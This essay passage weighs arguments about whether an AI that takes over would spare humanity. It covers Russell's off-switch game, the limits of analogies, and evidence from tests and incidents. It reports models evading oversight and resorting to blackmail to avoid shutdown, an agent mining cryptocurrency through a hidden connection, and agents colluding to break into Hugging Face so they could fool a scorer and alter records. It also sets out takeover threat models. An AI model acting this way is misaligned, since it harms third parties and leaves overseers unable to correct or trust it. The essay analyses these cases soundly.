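The 85 per cent includes bargains with distant agents as well as concern for people. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He had also become more pessimistic about industrial growth, giving perhaps a 35 per cent chance that it would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them. His hope therefore rests more on the bargains than on kindness, and the bargains are the hardest part of the argument to check.

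John Clark Levin (2026) expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, little would stop the killing partway. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes. About half of them kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh galaxies against human lives, since present systems that defy people are often behaving irrationally when they do.

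Greenblatt's average of one half combines futures in which everyone dies with others in which few do, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die in any particular takeover. Levin's point about resistance is still a serious problem for the argument that sparing people would take few resources, which assumes that an AI can choose to leave them alone. Unlike gorillas, which can't organise against the people who clear their forests, humans could organise against an AI, and it would have to allow for that. People would be easiest to spare if they had already given up, or if the AI had won before they noticed.

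## Does it matter that people build and train the AI?

Whether an AI cared about people would depend on how it came to have its preferences. Developers can influence this because they design AI systems and try to train them to be good to people. Before releasing a system, they also do something like keeping a few animals in an enclosure, watching how they behave and breeding only from the kind ones. Gorillas could do none of this with humans. An AI could therefore become far more capable than people and still want what is good for them.

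Bostrom himself writes that "we get to make the first move" and asks whether people could set up starting conditions that would let them survive an intelligence explosion. He leaves the question open. Some of his critics think moving first is such a large advantage that the comparison with gorillas fails.

There is a good case that it matters. Evolution produced humans without regard to gorillas, whereas companies build AI to be useful to people, and customers avoid products they can't trust. Developers choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward. They can run it thousands of times in controlled situations and discard the versions that behave badly. Because the system learns from human writing, it picks up human ideas of harm, fairness and consent. As Thorstad pointed out, people in the Bit Universe would be setting the weight the AI gives to their own region.

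### A problem people can expect to solve

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but thinks it is reasonable to expect a solution. He compares the problem to making better batteries. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers could not yet build a battery that would take it 600, but they could expect to do so by continuing the same kind of work. By contrast, nobody knows how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, so it would be odd to start building cages for one. Agar thinks research on AI will show people how to control it, and that delaying the research would delay the solution.

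Bostrom imagines many ways of restraining a superintelligence and shows how it could get round each of them. Agar replies that this supports only the claim that people could do little if a superintelligence set out to exterminate them. It does not make such an attempt likely.

Agar thinks this is unlikely because machines are slow to become good at acting in the world. In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. He expects the first autonomous AIs to be similarly clumsy, which would give people time to notice bad goals and correct them. A computer with the goal of giving people cancer would reveal that goal by recommending tobacco and sunbeds. It might suffocate its operator, but to start a nuclear war it would have to outwit the people who control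 the weapons.

Agar compares building and training an AI to bringing up children. Some children grow up to be murderers, but parents have some power to prevent it. Programmers could also rewrite an AI's code, which parents cannot do to a teenager. He argues that AIs would also keep each other in check as they became more capable. Agar accepts that some risk would remain, but he compares it to the risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, which most healthy people sensibly accept for the sake of the exercise.

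Agar was right that AI agents would arrive gradually and that the early ones would make conspicuous mistakes. The comparison with batteries is weaker, because a manufacturer can measure a car's range before selling it by driving until the battery is flat, but nobody can safely test what an AI would do once people could no longer stop it. A system might behave well in every test only because it had never had the chance to gain anything by behaving badly.

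Agar's conditional also leaves out part of the resource argument, although he quotes Yudkowsky's remark about atoms. An AI could take people's land or electricity for some other purpose without ever forming the goal of exterminating anyone. Developers would probably notice an AI with the goal of killing people, but they might see nothing wrong with one that kept finding uses for more electricity, because they expect that of a successful product.

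### Chimpanzees or golden retrievers?

Other critics object to any argument about AI from analogy. Writers have compared AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, a sorcerer's apprentice and a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to maul its owner. The critics say these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AIs work, but make readers feel they have seen a detailed model. Writers also tend to choose the comparison that suits their conclusion, and could as easily compare AI to a golden retriever as to a chimpanzee. Anyone using animals as evidence would have to collect all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones.

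These critics instead picture a future in which people shape AIs to fill roles in human society. The AIs speak human languages, work beside people and befriend many of them, and governments tighten oversight as the AIs' effects grow. The critics extrapolate this picture from existing systems and say that it is not an argument.

Defenders of analogies reply that the AIs in question do not exist yet, so nobody can study how they really work. They say that the picture of sociable AIs growing up among people implicitly compares them to children, and that an explicit comparison is easier to challenge. They think people should judge a comparison by the particular point it makes. Physicists can compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings even though the two are different things. Some defenders add that familiar comparisons are the most likely to mislead, because people easily assume that future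 AIs will behave like today's chatbots, while few feel sure what aliens would do. Critics answer that the word "alien" also brings to mind a ready-made picture, usually of a ruthless invader from a film.

The gorilla analogy illustrates dependence well but poorly predicts how an AI would treat people. Golden retrievers are friendly because people decided for many generations which dogs could breed, which is good evidence that selection can produce affection. But no animal has ever become more powerful than its breeders, so the example provides little evidence about whether the affection would last in one that did.

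### Training is less precise than design

Agar expected programmers to find and rewrite the lines of code causing the problem, but a modern AI model has no lines of code that state its goals. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and they cannot simply inspect those numbers to learn its goals. If the system scores well by pursuing a goal that usually goes along with what the developers wanted, training will strengthen that goal instead of the intended one.

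Agar notes that natural selection made sex pleasurable, which led people to have children, but people then invented contraception and kept the pleasure without the children. Critics of AI analogies think evolution is also a poor comparison, because training an AI is more like one person's learning than a species' evolution, and many people grow up with much the same values as their parents. But parents build on the human social instincts a child is born with, and developers cannot assume that an AI would learn the same values from the same upbringing.

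Even if developers could write goals directly into an AI, they would still face the King Midas problem, in which people get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the problem to building machines that pursue a fixed objective. This works for Go, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning, but not in the wider world, where people cannot list everything they care about.

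Russell has since described another way for AIs to acquire unwanted goals. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he says that around 2020 developers started making AIs by training them to imitate people. The people whose words they learn from want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and he expects the imitations to acquire the same aims. This would weaken Pinker and LeCun's reassurance, since a machine could copy competitive urges without having inherited them. But people also write about kindness, promises and restraint, so imitation could also pass on reasons to spare people.

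### Ants that give humans instructions

Developers might build an AI that does what people ask and still get a bad result because people did not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have gained the power to make humans serve them. He assumes the humans obey, and looks for instructions that would turn out well by the ants' standards. He tells the story through invented memoirs by the humans.

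| What the humans must or may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, and nothing else | Disease destroys colonies because the humans never studied it |
| Act freely, with the killing of anteaters as their reward | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| Study freely, but only pass on information | They identify a deadly fungus but cannot explain it to the ants |
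| Study freely, but act only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse |
| Protect the ant hill without ever changing it | They spread through the galaxy to defend the ants, which never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues about what that is, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

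The anteater farms resemble Bostrom's paperclip machine, but people can see in advance what is wrong with telling a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, or understood them even afterwards. Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would likewise have options that no human could conceive of, so nobody would think to forbid them. Narrow instructions would avoid some of these dangers but would also rule out much of the help. The same trade-off applies to mountain gorillas, which benefit from vets but could never have asked for one.

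Conitzer acknowledges that his comparison is limited, since ants and humans both evolved, whereas people will have made the AI. He also assumes an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. If Vinding is right that no such gap can open again, people could understand most of what an AI proposed, given time and help. Conitzer doubts this, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after developing it. But he suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI have more modest systems in mind. Such systems could still be dangerous, and existing control methods may be useful for them.

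Unlike ants, people can also ask questions. Someone who does not know how a drug works can ask what it does, hear about the side effects and refuse it. Asking would protect people from many unwelcome surprises if the AI answered honestly and they knew enough to ask. It would help less with the last arrangement in the table, where the humans decide what the ants would want and the ants cannot correct them.

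### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but do not know exactly what these are. The machine starts with a range of guesses and improves them by observing what people choose, say, request and forbid. Russell and his colleagues model this as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded for satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what these are.

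The main attraction is that such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action with a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of costing the owner 10. If it acts at once, the average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it asks first, and the owner switches it off whenever the action would be harmful, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, where *u* is the unknown value of the action and E stands for an average over the robot's guesses,

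E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

The left side is the robot's expected payoff if it leaves the decision to its owner, and the right side is its expected payoff from the better of acting at once and doing nothing. Leaving the switch alone is never worse for the robot, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by letting its owner decide.

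The result depends on the owner choosing well. If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot does better by ignoring its owner once *e* is above 0.3. Human mistakes also make preferences hard to learn. Russell points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude the person wanted to lose.

A machine like this would also be careful with things whose value it did not know. In the Bit Universe, the agent burned people's region because it was certain that the pattern 1010 was worth nothing. An agent that thought people might need the pattern would have a reason to leave it alone. This answers the resource argument directly, without requiring anyone to write down a complete list of human values.

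Russell lists several remaining problems. The machine has to weigh different people's preferences against each other, including those of people who want to harm others. Preferences also change, and a machine might slowly mould people into wanting whatever was easiest to provide. He is even less hopeful about enforcement, because someone who wanted to take over the world could build an AI without the safeguards. Even helpful machines could lead to the slow loss of control he describes. Developers would also have to adopt the design, which is quite different from training a system to imitate people.

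### The baby and its mother

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. A baby cannot force its mother to do anything, but she finds its crying hard to bear and cares what happens to it. Hinton suggested that developers try to give AIs something like a mother's instincts, because people would not be able to keep control by being stronger.

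The example shows that the more powerful side does not always get its way, which the gorilla analogy can make easy to forget. But a mother's concern for her baby comes from a very long history in which neglected babies tended to die, not from anything the baby did. AI developers would have to produce something as reliable in a few years of training. The baby's control is also narrow. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and when it sees a doctor. People with an AI like that might be safe and well looked after without having the autonomy Russell wants them to keep. Babies also grow up and take over their own lives, whereas people might never catch up with the AI.

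### Tests of self-preservation

The behaviour of current AI systems gives some idea of how well training works. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which models acted against the people in charge of them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that several leading models tried to protect themselves and evade oversight, and often kept up the deception when questioned. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4 model could resort to blackmail when its assigned goal conflicted with its company's plans, even after acknowledging that this was unethical.

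Hindustan Times reports that Russell bases his claim that AIs have a strong instinct for self-preservation on such results, but the claim goes further than the results do. The researchers designed the situations to provoke misbehavior, for example by letting a model find evidence both that an engineer was about to switch it off and that he had done something he wanted to hide. We can't tell from a high rate of blackmail in such a scenario how often a model would try it in an ordinary office. A model trained on many stories about machines fighting for survival may be continuing the story. It may also be responding to signs that it is in a test.

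The complaint that the scenarios are artificial is fair but only partly reassuring, because a system that is playing a part can still blackmail someone. The tests show that training has not reliably removed this behaviour. They don't show whether the model was imitating people's fear of death or had worked out, like Omohundro's chess robot, that it could not finish its task if it was switched off.

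To find out which models were most likely to cause trouble, Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on their unwanted motives, their ability to do harm and their skill at escaping notice. They multiplied the scores, since a model low on any of them should be less dangerous. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models did harm undetected in 400 simulated cases. For individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. Both the scores and the harm rates come from contained tests, so the result shows that simple tests can predict the outcome of more elaborate ones, but not how well they would predict a real loss of control.

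The same study offers some evidence that developers' choices matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often. Greater capability did not by itself make a model more dangerous. But Alibaba's Qwen models had stronger unwanted motives when they reasoned at length before answering, so a change that makes a system more capable can also make its goals worse.

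### Agents that took what nobody had given them

Some systems have taken computing power or access without anyone setting up a scenario to tempt them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent, on Alibaba's cloud computers. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks. The researchers learned of this after security alarms went off, though they at first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting.

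Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with warnings about instrumental convergence, and the researchers called the behaviour "instrumental side effects". Of these cases, it comes closest to the resource argument, because the agent took processors that people wanted for something else. But it is unclear what the agent stood to gain. Omohundro's robot takes computing power because this helps it win at chess, whereas mining cryptocurrency took computing power away from ROME's own training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that the agent was pursuing a high score and made no conscious decision to go rogue. That may be right about consciousness, but it doesn't explain how mining could have raised the score. The case shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but it is weaker evidence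 that the agent had a plan that needed money or computing power.

The motive is clearer in an incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had worked out how to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers.

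The attack fits the argument about indifference well. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it seemed to have something useful to them, not out of hostility. Their goal was as narrow as winning at chess, yet it led them to break into another company's computers and seek access nobody had granted. METR also reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. This supports Russell's reply to Brooks that a machine can understand the harm it does without being moved to avoid it. It also shows the limits of asking a model about its morals, as Thorstad did with GPT-4o.

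The incident fits less well with the idea that AIs put their own survival first. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. They also didn't seem to be plotting against humanity. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents tried to alter records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They cared about the records because they thought the scorer would read them.

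The agents did not keep each other in check as Agar had hoped. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. They were not a random sample, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never took part in the exchange. But among those that did, contact with other AIs spread the bad behaviour.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She fears that a later group of agents could hide inside an AI company and gradually gain control of the systems it builds. A reader of her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. The two readings are compatible, since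 the resource argument describes an AI that takes what it needs because it is trying very hard to complete a task. The July agents, however, lacked a goal that outlasted the test. METR did not investigate how training had produced their behaviour or whether they would have done something worse, so the incident gives little indication of how far they would have gone.

### Repairing what goes wrong

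Developers can correct at least some of these failures. After Huang and colleagues gave models further training aimed at the weaknesses they had found and added outside monitoring, the models failed less often and kept their general abilities. The team that trained ROME sorted the unsafe behaviour into types and collected examples to train and test against it. Nobody can do anything like this to a species that evolved on its own, so people's position does differ from the gorillas' in this respect. These cases also match Agar's prediction, since the early failures were conspicuous and people survived them.

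It is hard to know whether a repair has changed what a system is trying to do or only what it does when someone is checking. Cotra points out that the July agents were not trying very hard to escape human attention, and thinks they could easily have escaped it if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. If developers train a system on the failures they detect, it may learn to avoid the behaviour or to avoid detection, and either would improve its score. More tests would help developers tell which it had learned while the system was still weak enough to retrain, but a dominant AI could refuse retraining.
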